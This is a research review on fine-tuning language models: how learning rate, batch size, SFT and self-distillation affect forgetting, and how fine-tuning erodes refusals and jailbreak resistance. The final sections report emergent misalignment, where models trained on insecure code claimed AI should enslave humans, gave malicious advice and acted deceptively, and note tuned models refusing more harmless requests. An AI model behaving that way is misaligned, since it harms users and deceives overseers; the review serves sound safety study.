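Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, but many fine-tuning sets contain only examples. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) introduces self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), an on-policy method for such sets. The same model acts as a student, which is given only the question and generates its own answer, and as a teacher, which is given the question and the example answer. Training moves the student's token probabilities towards the teacher's at each position in the student's answer. The teacher's weights are a slowly updated average of the student's.

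The method relies on the model's ability to use an example in its prompt. On a test of calling software tools, Qwen2.5-7B solved 42% of the problems without an example and all of them with one. The teacher also diverged less from the original model than an SFT model did (0.68 versus 1.26).

These are the reported scores in percent. The general score averages six tests, on which the original model scored 65.5.

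| Target task | Target, original | Target, SFT | Target, SDFT | General, SFT | General, SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 32.1 | 66.2 | 70.2 | 53.4 | 64.5 |
| Tool use | 42.9 | 63.2 | 70.6 | 56.0 | 65.4 |
| Medicine | 30.1 | 35.5 | 40.2 | 60.2 | 65.4 |

SDFT was better on both counts in every row. For each method, though, Shenfeld and colleagues tried three learning rates (5e-6, 1e-5 and 5e-5), three batch sizes and one or two epochs, and kept the model with the best validation score on the target task. The sweep could therefore have included a gentler SFT run that scored nearly as well on the target task but was not reported.

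The earlier experiments in *RL's Razor* are less open to this objection, because Shenfeld and colleagues plotted dozens of runs and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved. But their lowest SFT learning rate for language models was 1e-5, on a model with 3 billion weights. Lin and colleagues had found a large difference in forgetting between two lower rates, 1e-6 and 5e-6, on a model of the same size and family.

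### The same experiments with gentler settings

Joshi and colleagues went back to these experiments, kept SFT and its off-policy data, and changed only the learning rate and batch size. On tool use they got these results with Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over three random seeds:

| Training | Learning rate | Batch size | Tool use | Six general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 41.2 | 65.0 |
| SFT | 5e-5 | 64 | 67.4 | 54.3 |
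| SFT | 1e-5 | 16 | 66.3 | 63.5 |
| SDFT | 1e-5 | 64 | 67.4 | 64.4 |

The two SFT runs differ by only one question out of 97 on the tool-use test. Anyone who chose by that score alone would have picked the harsher run, which scored 9.3 points lower on general ability.

They also repeated four of the comparisons by Chen and colleagues. Each cell gives the gain on the target task and then the change in the average of the other tests:

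| Model and target task | SFT, original settings | SFT, gentler settings | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | +9.3, −33.0 | +12.1, +0.6 | +12.0, −1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | +22.6, −25.9 | +18.2, −1.6 | +21.4, −2.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | +4.3, −24.0 | +6.2, −2.7 | +8.7, −0.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, IFEval | +26.3, −20.8 | +24.6, −3.9 | +21.6, −0.3 |

For the 8-billion-weight model trained on MMLU, new settings turned a 33-point loss in retention into a small rise and also increased the gain on MMLU, so the original settings were a poor choice even for someone who cared only about MMLU. In the other three rows, GRPO kept a small advantage in at least one respect, but it was much smaller than the original gap.

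The paper by Chen and colleagues gives a learning rate of 5e-6 for the larger models, but their released training script uses 5e-5 for SFT. Joshi and colleagues followed the script, which probably has the rate used in the original experiments. At 5e-5, the drop after IFEval training was 25.9 points, close to the published 27.8, while a run at 5e-6 with a smaller batch lost only 1.6.

Joshi and colleagues left out Countdown because the released example answers contain no reasoning. GRPO had its largest advantage in learning on that task, so their reply does not cover the strongest case for reinforcement learning.

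### Batch size and the amount of training

The gentler runs changed two settings at once, and the two changes have opposite effects on the amount of training. Over two epochs with cosine decay to zero, $N$ examples at batch size $b$ take $2N/b$ steps at an average of half the peak rate $\eta_{\max}$, so the learning rates sum to

$$S = \frac{2N}{b}\cdot\frac{\eta_{\max}}{2} = \frac{N\,\eta_{\max}}{b}$$

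For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, the harsher run used a learning rate of 5e-5 and a batch size of 128, and the gentler run used 1e-5 and 16. The gentler run had one-fifth the learning rate but eight times as many steps, so its learning rate summed over all steps was 1.6 times as large. This ratio was also 1.6 for both experiments with the 1-billion-weight model, and it was 0.8 for tool use. Only the gentler IFEval run with the larger Llama had much less training by this measure, with a ratio of 0.4.

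In three of these five comparisons, the model that forgot far less had more training by this measure. This is some of the best evidence that smaller steps reduce forgetting by themselves, which the medical-calculation experiments could not establish. It is not conclusive, because small batches give noisier gradients. With Adam, these partly cancel, so the weights can move less for the same sum.

The arithmetic may also explain why Chen and colleagues dismissed a smaller learning rate. They tried SFT on the original model's own answers at 1e-5 instead of 1e-4, for up to ten epochs, and found less forgetting but a lower target score. If they used their usual batch size of 128, the summed learning rate per training example was only about 3.9e-7 even in the ten-epoch run. It was 1.25e-6, or 3.2 times as much, in Joshi and colleagues' successful 1-billion-weight runs, which used a learning rate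 of 2e-5 and a batch size of 16.

Joshi and colleagues also report that, below the learning rate at which catastrophic forgetting began, a batch size of 16 gave gains similar to or larger than those at 32 and 64, without worse retention. Above that rate, the effect of batch size varied by task and method. They attribute the better gains to the extra training steps that a smaller batch gives in a fixed number of epochs. The low learning rate therefore probably did most to preserve the old abilities, while the small batch let the model learn enough in two epochs.

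The best SFT setting had a batch size of 16 for all three of their main tasks and both model sizes. That was the smallest size they tried, so the optimum may be lower.

### Two rules for choosing

For their main comparison, Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the chemistry questions, the tool-use examples and the bar-exam questions. Every run lasted two epochs, with warmup and cosine decay. They tried seven learning rates and three batch sizes, giving 21 combinations for SFT. SDFT had 42 because they also tried two speeds for updating the teacher. They trained each combination with three seeds.

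The general score is an average across nine groups of abilities: programming, following instructions, factual accuracy, general knowledge, common sense, working out what a pronoun refers to, competition mathematics and two kinds of safety behaviour. The researchers chose settings on validation questions and reported scores on separate test questions, except for tool use, where they had to use the same 97 questions for both.

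Their main rule picks the settings $\lambda$ with the highest

$$U(\lambda) = \text{gain}(\lambda) - \text{forgetting}(\lambda)$$

The alternative sets a forgetting budget $\epsilon$ in advance and takes the largest gain within it:

$$\max_\lambda\ \text{gain}(\lambda)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{forgetting}(\lambda)\le\epsilon$$

The first rule gave these results, in percentage points. The comparison was repeated on the 14-billion-weight version of the model, with six learning rates.

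| Model and task | SFT gain | SFT forgetting | SDFT gain | SDFT forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, chemistry | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| 7B, tool use | 28.5 | 2.8 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| 7B, bar exam | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |
| 14B, chemistry | 26.5 | 1.3 | 29.8 | 3.1 |
| 14B, tool use | 7.6 | 1.6 | 6.9 | 2.0 |
| 14B, bar exam | 19.9 | 5.3 | 24.6 | 3.0 |

On chemistry and tool use, the two methods' combined scores are within 1.5 points of each other. On the bar exam, SDFT leads by 7.9 points with the smaller model and 7.1 with the larger one.

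Choosing settings by gain alone was sometimes harmless, as on 7B tool use, where it gave the same settings as the combined rule. On chemistry, however, it raised SFT's gain by 2.2 points and its forgetting by 7.1 points. On the bar exam, it raised SDFT's gain by 0.1 points and its forgetting by 3.1 points.

The combined rule weighs one target test against the average of nine groups, so a nine-point loss on a single group lowers $U$ by only one point. In the winning SFT run on chemistry, IFEval fell from 73% to 64%, and a six-point gain in programming offset part of that loss in the average. Someone who needs a model to follow instructions should set a separate limit on how far the IFEval score may fall.

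### The bar exam under a budget

The largest gains within a budget of 2 or 3 points of forgetting were as follows:

| Task (7B model) | SFT, 2 points | SDFT, 2 points | SFT, 3 points | SDFT, 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 | 31.2 | 35.6 | 36.0 |
| Tool use | 25.1 | 27.1 | 28.5 | 28.5 |
| Bar exam | 7.3 | 8.6 | 7.3 | 18.5 |

On the bar exam, raising the limit on forgetting from 2 to 3 points increases SDFT's best allowed gain by 9.9 points but leaves SFT's unchanged. The SFT run that gained 23.3 points exceeds both limits because its forgetting was 9.9 points.

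The two rules therefore select very different SFT models for the same task. The harsher model has a combined score of 23.3 − 9.9 = 13.4. The gentler one gained 7.3 points and forgot at most 2 on the validation tests, so its combined score is at least about 5.3. The harsher model scores much higher when gains and losses count equally, but the gentler one scores higher if a lost point counts more than about twice as much as a gained one. The right weight depends on what the model is for, so no experiment can settle it.

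SFT may have done badly here partly because training was limited to two epochs. The bar-exam set is the smallest of the three, so two epochs at batch size 16 make only 188 steps, compared with about 335 for chemistry and 506 for tool use. At 1e-5, the learning rates summed over all steps come to 9.4e-4, which may be too little to learn the task, whatever the effect on retention. Joshi and colleagues tried a third epoch on chemistry, where it helped a little, but they report no bar-exam run longer than two epochs. The obvious test would be six or eight epochs at a low rate. Without it, SDFT's advantage on this task is less certain than it appears from the table.

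The bar-exam scores also mix learning with recall. After exact duplicates were gone, many test questions were still rewordings of training questions.

### Four runs instead of 21

Testing nine groups of abilities after every run takes a lot of compute. Joshi and colleagues found that most of the abilities rose and fell together across settings, so a few tests could stand in for all of them. Of the 84 possible sets of three groups, 23 led to the same choice of settings on chemistry as the full nine, for both SFT and SDFT. They kept the set made up of MMLU, competition mathematics and a test of refusing harmful prompts. This set then led to the same settings as the full nine on tool use and the bar exam.

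They also propose a short search through the settings:

1. Take the smallest batch size and the middle learning rate.
2. If the model forgot more than 2 points, try the middle of the lower rates. Otherwise, try the middle of the higher ones. Continue until no rates are left.
3. Take the run with the best combined score and try the next larger batch size at the same rate. If that is better, repeat the search at the new batch size, and if not, stop.

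With seven learning rates, step 2 takes three runs. On chemistry, the search starts at 3e-5, which is the best rate. Forgetting is under 2 points there, so the next two runs use higher rates, but neither does better. One more run tests a larger batch, bringing the total to four runs instead of 21.

The search found the best SFT settings for chemistry and tool use. On the bar exam, it ended 2.7 points below the best combined score. The run with that score used a learning rate of 5e-5 and lost 9.9 points to forgetting, so a search that turns back at 2 points of forgetting never reaches it. Missing that run is hardly a failure if a 9.9-point loss is unacceptable.

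Joshi and colleagues designed the search after seeing that low learning rates and small batches did well, then tested it on the same runs. The search is still a sensible default, because a user learns more from four runs that include a test of old abilities than from many runs scored only on the target task.

A warning sign that required no tests of old abilities would take even less work to check. But weight drift did not distinguish the runs that forgot catastrophically from the others, and Joshi and colleagues found that training loss on the new task did not either.

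They did not report trying the measure that *RL's Razor* recommends, which is divergence from the original model on the new task's prompts and needs no old test data. This divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting in one set of language models and about 27% in another, so it could help spot the worst runs but is too imprecise to choose between similar ones.

### Anchored Learning against a fixed low rate

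Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control*, tried to get the benefits of staying close without on-policy data. Their method, Anchored Learning, begins with ordinary SFT at 1e-5 and keeps the resulting model only as a guide. Training then starts again from the original model. In each round, the target for every token lies between the current model's probabilities and the guide's:

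$$q(y) \propto p_{\text{current}}(y)^{1-\alpha}\; p_{\text{guide}}(y)^{\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the target is halfway between them on a logarithmic scale. The model trains for five epochs to match this target before a new one replaces it. Over five rounds, the model makes 25 passes over the data.

This has the same form as the simplified update that Lin and colleagues used in their theory, with the guide in place of the training data. Wang and colleagues prove that each target is a limited distance from the current model, but their proof does not limit the total distance over all rounds. In their idealised version, which averages the probabilities directly, only $0.5^5$, or 3%, of the original model's predictions would remain after five rounds, and the rest would come from a guide that had forgotten nearly everything. If the method works, it must be because of the path the weights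 take, or because the matching is imperfect or confined to the fine-tuning prompts.

They compared it with SFT at a fixed learning rate of 1e-6. The target tasks were iGSM (artificial grade-school mathematics), MedCalc and IFEval. The general scores are average percentages across their six other tests.

| Model and task | Target, 1e-6 | Target, Anchored | General, original | General, 1e-6 | General, Anchored |
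|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, iGSM | 93.0 | 93.6 | 57.1 | 49.6 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MedCalc | 54.4 | 56.3 | 57.1 | 47.8 | 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, IFEval | 44.9 | 65.2 | 57.1 | 55.4 | 54.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, iGSM | 64.8 | 99.4 | 43.2 | 42.4 | 44.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MedCalc | 51.3 | 56.4 | 43.2 | 41.3 | 42.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, IFEval | 64.2 | 60.0 | 43.2 | 40.3 | 43.0 |

Anchored Learning beat the low learning rate on both scores in four of the six rows. Its clearest success was with Llama on iGSM, where the model learned much less at the low rate. In general ability, Anchored Learning was ahead by about 1 to 4 points in five rows and behind by about 1 point in the other, Qwen on IFEval. Four of the six general tests are the ordinary and extended versions of two programming tests.

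The low-rate runs are also a weak baseline, because 1e-6 was the only low rate tested. SFT at 1e-5 scored 100% on iGSM with both models but lost nearly all general ability, so the best rate for Llama probably lies between the two. The comparison that matters is with SFT tuned for both gain and retention, which Wang and colleagues did not run. Their method also takes 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as SFT, enough for another SFT run at a different rate.

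Anchored Learning looks more useful for learning several tasks in a row. After Qwen2.5-3B was trained on iGSM, MedCalc and IFEval in turn, it still scored 70% on iGSM with Anchored Learning, compared with 33% with SFT at a learning rate of 1e-6. General scores were about equal (51.8% and 52.3%).

### What on-policy training still adds

The same off-policy examples produced catastrophic forgetting at one setting and almost none at another, so off-policy training alone does not explain why SFT forgets. *RL's Razor* had already shown that SFT could forget less than reinforcement learning if the labels were close to the model's own predictions.

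On-policy data still seems to reduce forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues found that, on chemistry questions, the two on-policy training objectives they tested preserved more general ability than the two off-policy ones, and that learning from wrong answers made little difference. In their robot-control experiment, reinforcement learning retained more than SFT even though they tried SFT learning rates as low as 1e-6, so the objection about high learning rates does not apply there.

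The bar exam is the strongest remaining case for SDFT among the language-model tasks that Joshi and colleagues tested. The largest part of SDFT's advantage in that test came from competition mathematics, where the 7B model scored 70% after SDFT and 53% after SFT. This may be because the bar-exam examples contain explanations written in another style, and SFT replaces the model's own way of reasoning with that style. SDFT trains on text that the student model wrote, so it should disturb the model's reasoning less.

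A result from Shenfeld and colleagues fits this explanation. They trained Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model that reasons at length before answering, on medical answers that contained no reasoning. SFT lowered its accuracy on the medical task from 31% to 24% and shortened its answers by 29%. SDFT raised accuracy to 44% and shortened answers by only 9%. No one has reported whether a gentler SFT run would avoid these declines.

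On-policy training did not protect every ability better. In the six comparisons under the combined rule, the SFT models followed instructions at least as well as the SDFT models. After 7B chemistry training, for example, the IFEval score was 64% with SFT and 58% with SDFT.

On-policy training also has limits as a way to learn. Wang and colleagues tried SFT on fresh correct answers from the model itself, the approximately on-policy method that Chen and colleagues recommend. Qwen2.5-3B kept nearly all its general ability but improved only from 18% to 29% on iGSM, compared with 93% for ordinary SFT at a learning rate of 1e-6. A model that rarely solves a task produces few correct answers to learn from. SDFT avoids this problem by showing the teacher the answer, but with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model it did worse than SFT on chemistry, because the smaller model made poor use of that answer.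 Shenfeld and colleagues also struggled to use SDFT to turn an ordinary model into one that reasons step by step.

In a test of learning new facts, SDFT scored 89% on questions about disasters in 2025, and SFT scored 80%. On questions that used the facts indirectly, SDFT scored 98% and SFT again scored 80%. The comparison favoured SDFT because its teacher saw the source article as well as the answer, and because it could train for four epochs while SFT had at most two. Shenfeld and colleagues report that SFT rarely improved after the first epoch, so access to the article probably mattered more than the extra epochs.

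Recent papers on self-distillation make more cautious claims about it. *iSDFT* (2026) describes the original SDFT as the option that most favours learning, because SDFT treats the teacher as the complete target, and proposes limiting the teacher's influence. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) analyses both methods mathematically and finds little difference between them in learning a single task. Both papers appeared shortly before the one by Joshi and colleagues, so neither is a reply to it.

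SDFT is more robust to the choice of learning rate. In the sweeps by Joshi and colleagues, it had a wider range of learning rates between mild forgetting (a loss of over 2 points) and catastrophic forgetting (over 12), and SDFT models lost less beyond that range. But at the highest rate, scores on tests with written answers fell by at least 20 points with either method.

SDFT's robustness requires extra computation, which can be compared with the computation needed to tune SFT. Shenfeld and colleagues estimate that SDFT takes about 2.5 times the computation and four times the training time of SFT, because the student has to write answers during training. Joshi and colleagues estimate 1.9 times the training resources. One SDFT run is thus roughly equivalent to two to four SFT runs, and four runs are enough for the short search. On tasks like chemistry or tool use, the search is the better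 choice. SDFT is worth the extra resources when SFT causes too much forgetting even at its best settings, as on the bar exam, or when the user has no tests for the abilities that matter and so cannot choose settings by retention.

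## Refusals and other safety behaviour

Fine-tuning can make an aligned model more willing to help with harmful requests without any visible effect on the target task or on tests of knowledge. A low learning rate considerably reduces this loss of safety but does not eliminate it, and offers little protection when the narrow data teach bad behaviour.

### Refusals lost to harmless data

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) made the problem widely known in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned two aligned chat models on ordinary instruction data and then gave them 330 harmful requests in 11 categories that the developers' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). The table gives the percentage of answers that scored 5. Alpaca and Dolly are general collections of instructions with answers, and LLaVA-Instruct consists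 of questions about images.

| Model | Training data | Before | After one epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B chat | Alpaca | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Llama 2 7B chat | Dolly | 0.6 | 12.1 |
| Llama 2 7B chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0.0 | 18.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5 | 31.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5 | 23.9 |

The Llama runs used the officially recommended learning rate of 2e-5 and batch size of 128, so a single pass at standard settings was enough to weaken refusals. After fine-tuning, both models complied more often with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with other harmful requests.

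Qi and colleagues also trained Llama on Alpaca at a higher learning rate, 5e-5, with batch sizes of 16, 32 and 64. Higher rates and smaller batches generally led to more harmful answers. But these runs also involved 5 to 20 times as much training as the standard one, measured by the sum of the learning rates, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from larger steps and how much from longer training.

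Training for more epochs did not reliably increase the rate of harmful answers. Qi and colleagues suggest that an overfitted model gets worse at answering harmful requests along with everything else. If so, a falling rate of harmful answers may reflect lost ability rather than a return to refusing. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites a study by Lyu and colleagues (2024) in which harmfulness generally rose with the number of epochs, and notes that most such experiments are run only once, at one setting.

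Kalajdzievski found a similar loss with LoRA, again within one epoch. Llama 2 7B chat refused 32 of 50 harmful requests before fine-tuning, 24 after training on news articles and 16 after training on OpenOrca instructions. The tuned models lost 25% and 50% of the original refusals, and neither refused a request that the original had accepted. Fifty requests is a small sample, but even the news-trained model's eight lost refusals, with no new ones, would be unlikely by chance.

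It is strange, though, that the model initially refused only 32 of 50 harmful requests, when Qi and colleagues got almost no fully harmful answers from theirs. The two tests used different requests and criteria, and perhaps different prompt formats.

In this experiment, fine-tuning on instruction data halved the model's refusals but barely changed its accuracy on science reasoning questions, while fine-tuning on news articles reduced refusals less and clearly lowered that accuracy. Kalajdzievski attributes the larger drop in refusals to the instruction data training the model to do as it is told.

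### How far better settings help

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that poor settings cause much of this damage. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B chat on Dolly and gave it 520 harmful requests. At their default settings, the model answered 16.0% of the requests without a recognisable refusal, compared with 4.6% after they tuned the learning rate, batch size and number of epochs. For fine-tuning on Alpaca, the same tuning reduced the rate from 18.5% to 8.1%.

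Their experiment with epochs bears directly on the one-epoch rule. At a learning rate of 5e-5, harmful answers were frequent from early in training and remained so regardless of the number of epochs. Training at a lower rate, with more epochs to make up for the slower learning, produced 8.6% harmful answers, compared with 15.6% for shorter training at the higher rate, and the helpfulness scores were similar.

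The helpfulness scores are less reliable than the safety scores. They come from MT-Bench, in which a judge model rates answers from 1 to 10. Kim and colleagues report two different scores for the default Dolly model, 3.88 and 4.46, with the same rate of harmful answers. That discrepancy is larger than the difference between the default model and the best tuned one (4.46 and 4.89), so the apparent improvement is weak evidence that tuning increased helpfulness, though tuning probably did not reduce it much.

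Results on two other models and on harder requests were weaker. These are percentages of harmful requests answered after training on Dolly, followed by the percentage of harmless but suspicious-looking requests answered:

| Model and settings | Plain harmful requests | Jailbreak prompts | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, default | 16.0 | 57.5 | 80.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, tuned | 4.6 | 48.9 | 74.8 |
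| Qwen2.5-3B, default | 63.5 | 83.1 | 88.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, tuned | 13.3 | 66.7 | 80.0 |
| Phi-3 3B, default | 49.0 | 80.0 | 82.9 |
| Phi-3 3B, tuned | 18.3 | 65.7 | 77.6 |

The tuned models still answered about half to two thirds of jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request, for example as fiction. They also refused more harmless requests than the default models did, so part of the improvement is general caution. Kim and colleagues give no scores for the original models in this comparison, so it is unclear how much of the remaining weakness fine-tuning caused.

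Kim and colleagues recommend larger batches, as the results of Qi and colleagues also suggest. This seems to contradict Joshi and colleagues, who got the best balance of gain and forgetting from SFT with the smallest batch size they tried. The learning rate may explain the disagreement, because small batches at a high rate mean many large, noisy steps. Joshi and colleagues found small batches harmless only below the rate at which catastrophic forgetting began, while Qi and colleagues tested small batches at a rate of 5e-5.

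Kim and colleagues got their best results from averaging weights during training, which reduced Llama's harmful answers on Dolly to 2.7%. Their printed formula doesn't fit their description of the method as a way of holding the model near its original weights. At the setting that produced the 2.7%, each new average keeps only a quarter of the previous one, so after ten steps the original weights would make up about a millionth of the average. Either the actual method differs from the formula, or it works for a reason other than staying near the original weights.

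The choice of data could matter more than any of these settings. Kim and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B chat on examples from Orca, a collection of the same kind as Kalajdzievski's OpenOrca. The model answered none of 520 harmful requests after training on 15,000 examples, and one after 50,000. Kalajdzievski's model had lost half its refusals. The two studies used different sampling, training and scoring methods. Kalajdzievski read the answers by hand, whereas Kim and colleagues searched them for phrases typical of refusals. Their list includes "illegal" and "Hello!", so a harmful answer containing either could be counted as a refusal.

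*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) ranked the Dolly examples by how much they were likely to weaken safety, split them into five groups, and trained Qwen3-8B on each group at different learning rates. The riskier groups weakened safety more at every learning rate, and lower rates weakened it less overall. At a learning rate of 1e-5, the model trained on the riskiest group still answered 13.9% of harmful requests.

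Mixing refusals into the training data also helps, but the learning rate still matters. When Qi and colleagues added 250 safety examples to Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers fell from 31.8% to 21.8%. With 1,000 examples it was 22.1%, still four times the original model's 5.5%. According to *AsFT* (2025), two defences based on safety data worked well only within a narrow range of learning rates, and harmfulness rose quickly outside it.

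Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue from theory in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* that some trade-off between safety and performance on the target task is unavoidable, and that its size depends on the data and the shape of the loss function. The experiments are compatible with this, because better settings can remove most of the avoidable harm to safety without removing the rest.

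### Why refusals may go before knowledge

One explanation is that the loss on refusals curves more sharply than the loss on ordinary answers. The damage grows with the square of the distance the weights move, so if the curvature is 25 times as great, the loss on refusals rises by the same amount in a fifth of the distance.

Kim and colleagues added random noise to the weights of an aligned model. When the noise reached a standard deviation of 0.004, the model had stopped refusing, but its helpfulness was declining only slowly. It could still answer, so incoherent output does not fully explain the loss of refusals.

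Noise of that size is large compared with ordinary fine-tuning. In the earlier example of 375 steps at a constant learning rate of 1e-5, the most any weight could move was roughly 0.00375. If fine-tuning removes refusals with smaller changes than the noise, those changes must point in directions that damage refusals more than random ones do. *AsFT* supports the idea that direction matters. It reports that moving a model's weights along the line between an unaligned model and an aligned one preserved safety, while moving them at right angles to that line quickly destroyed it. In a space of billions of dimensions, nearly every direction is almost at right angles to any given line, so many different weight changes can make a model unsafe.

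A second explanation is that harmless data can itself teach compliance. A typical instruction set has thousands of examples in which the model does what the user asks, and few or none in which it declines. The model should therefore learn to comply as early as it learns an answer format. If so, a very short run could weaken refusals before teaching much of the task. This explanation would also fit Kalajdzievski's results, since news articles contain no users making requests.

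Similarity between the fine-tuning data and safety data explains less. Kim and colleagues measured it at 0.002 for Dolly, 0.005 for Alpaca and 0.013 for Orca. Orca was the most similar to the safety data and did the least harm, but Alpaca was more similar than Dolly and did slightly more harm. They consider all three values too low to explain the differences.

Lost refusals can probably be recovered in many cases, but only if the developer notices they are gone. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* finds that the loss landscape for harmful content keeps its geometric structure after fine-tuning, and infers that safety behaviour has shifted within the weights rather than vanished. This agrees with the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, in which ten examples of refusals restored nearly all the lost ones.

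### Safety scores at settings chosen for gain and retention

Joshi and colleagues provide the best test of whether careful tuning also protects safety behaviour, because they counted it among the abilities to retain. The table shows the SFT models they selected using their combined rule, gain minus forgetting. "Harmful prompts" and "jailbreaks" are the percentages of those prompts that the model handled correctly. The last column averages scores on MMLU, two tests of common sense and language understanding, and TruthfulQA, where the model only has to rank given options in every test.

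| Model | Harmful prompts | Jailbreaks | MMLU | Four multiple-choice tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, original | 77.2 | 21.5 | 71.8 | 63.1 |
| 7B, chemistry | 75.1 | 18.0 | 71.5 | 62.7 |
| 7B, tool use | 73.8 | 17.6 | 71.5 | 61.7 |
| 7B, bar exam | 65.2 | 10.7 | 71.6 | 60.7 |
| 14B, original | 79.8 | 32.8 | 78.9 | 68.0 |
| 14B, chemistry | 77.9 | 24.9 | 77.8 | 66.9 |
| 14B, tool use | 78.2 | 26.6 | 78.3 | 66.9 |
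| 14B, bar exam | 73.5 | 15.2 | 78.7 | 65.8 |

In all six runs, both safety scores fell more than the multiple-choice average. After the bar-exam training, the 7B model lost 12 points on harmful prompts and 11 on jailbreaks but only 0.2 on MMLU.

The jailbreak scores understate the loss of resistance. The full test has 2,210 prompts, of which 210 are harmless and should be answered, so a model that answered everything would score about 9.5%. If the models answered all the harmless prompts, the original 7B model resisted about 13% of the harmful ones, the chemistry model 9% and the bar-exam model 1%. The bar-exam model's fall in score from 21.5 to 10.7 would then mean that it lost nearly all its resistance. The 14B model's resistance would have fallen from about 26% to 6% after bar-exam training.

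In the 7B bar-exam run, however, instruction following and competition mathematics both fell by more than either safety score. Those tests require written answers, as refusals do. These results support the claim that refusal behaviour weakens before multiple-choice knowledge does, but not that it weakens before everything else.

The bar-exam runs also used the highest learning rates in the table for their model size, 5e-5 for the 7B model and 4e-5 for the 14B. Learning rate alone cannot explain the safety losses, since the 7B tool-use run had a lower rate than the chemistry run (2e-5 against 3e-5) but lost slightly more on both safety tests. Joshi and colleagues do not give separate safety scores for the gentler bar-exam run that stayed within a small forgetting budget.

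On-policy training with SDFT did not solve the problem either. After training on chemistry and tool use, SDFT models resisted jailbreaks less well than SFT models at both model sizes. On 7B chemistry, for instance, SDFT scored 13.4% on jailbreak resistance and SFT scored 18.0%. After training on the bar exam, SDFT models did somewhat better than SFT models.

### Narrow data that teach bad conduct

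The training data discussed so far have been harmless. Short training does not protect a model against data that demonstrate harmful behaviour. Qi and colleagues found that a very small set of harmful examples could remove most of a model's refusals in a few training steps.

A less obvious danger comes from data that are bad in only one narrow respect. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user about them. In conversations unrelated to code, the model then asserted that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports that 6,000 examples were enough to cause this. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to a set of selected questions 20% of the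 time, while the original never did. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%.

The training was light by ordinary standards. *Replication of Betley et al. (2025)*, a blog post that follows the procedure as closely as possible for an open Qwen model, lists a single epoch at a learning rate of 1e-5. The earlier worked example used the same number of examples and epochs and the same peak learning rate. However, the post's own model did not become broadly misaligned. It was trained with its weights compressed to 4 bits, and it tended to answer questions with code.

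The size of the effect in open models is also disputed. A reader commenting on *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* points out that the rate for Qwen2.5-32B was only about 4% to 6%, and that the most striking figures depend on hand-picked questions or prompts that resemble the training data. Betley and colleagues report that asking for answers in a code format raises the rate.

Stopping before the end of the epoch does not look like a solution. Betley and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct every 10 steps while training it on either insecure or secure code. The two kinds of model began to differ in misalignment after about 40 of more than 300 steps. Their code had begun to differ earlier, and the models trained on insecure code kept improving at their task long after step 40. A full epoch is therefore far too long to avoid misalignment, while stopping at step 40 might avoid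 most of it but would leave the task only partly learned.

The number of epochs it takes for misalignment to appear depends on the model. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, after one epoch of full fine-tuning on other kinds of bad advice, up to 36% of a 14-billion-weight Qwen model's answers were misaligned. Gemma 3 12B took three epochs to reach 10%. A one-epoch limit would have helped with Gemma, but finding that out required testing the model.

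In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a learning-rate schedule that teaches the narrow task with less broad misalignment. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with cosine decay, cosine decay with restarts and several cyclic schedules, at learning rates of 1e-5 and 3e-5. In the cosine runs, they also varied the warmup from 5 to 80 steps, out of about 300. They then searched for pairs of runs where one run had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other.

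With only 24 test questions, the largest advantage from the choice of training schedule was about 17 points out of 100. With 320 questions about harmful behaviour, it shrank to about 2 points, so most of the apparent advantage had been noise. Models with lower training loss on the bad advice behaved worse elsewhere, whichever schedule they had used.

This differs from ordinary forgetting, where Rofin and colleagues found that lower learning rates preserved more general ability at the same training loss. Zhang and colleagues' schedule experiment used only one dataset and LoRA, and it included no constant learning rate, so it does not directly test cosine decay. Their result still suggests that neither the schedule nor the warmup is a simple fix.

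### Losing a behaviour and learning a new one

Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, and it can also apparently teach a model to volunteer malicious advice. Betley and colleagues found that either can happen without the other. Their insecure-code models typically still refused explicitly harmful requests but behaved badly in answer to innocent questions. Models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests showed the reverse pattern. A refusal test would therefore miss much of the misalignment.

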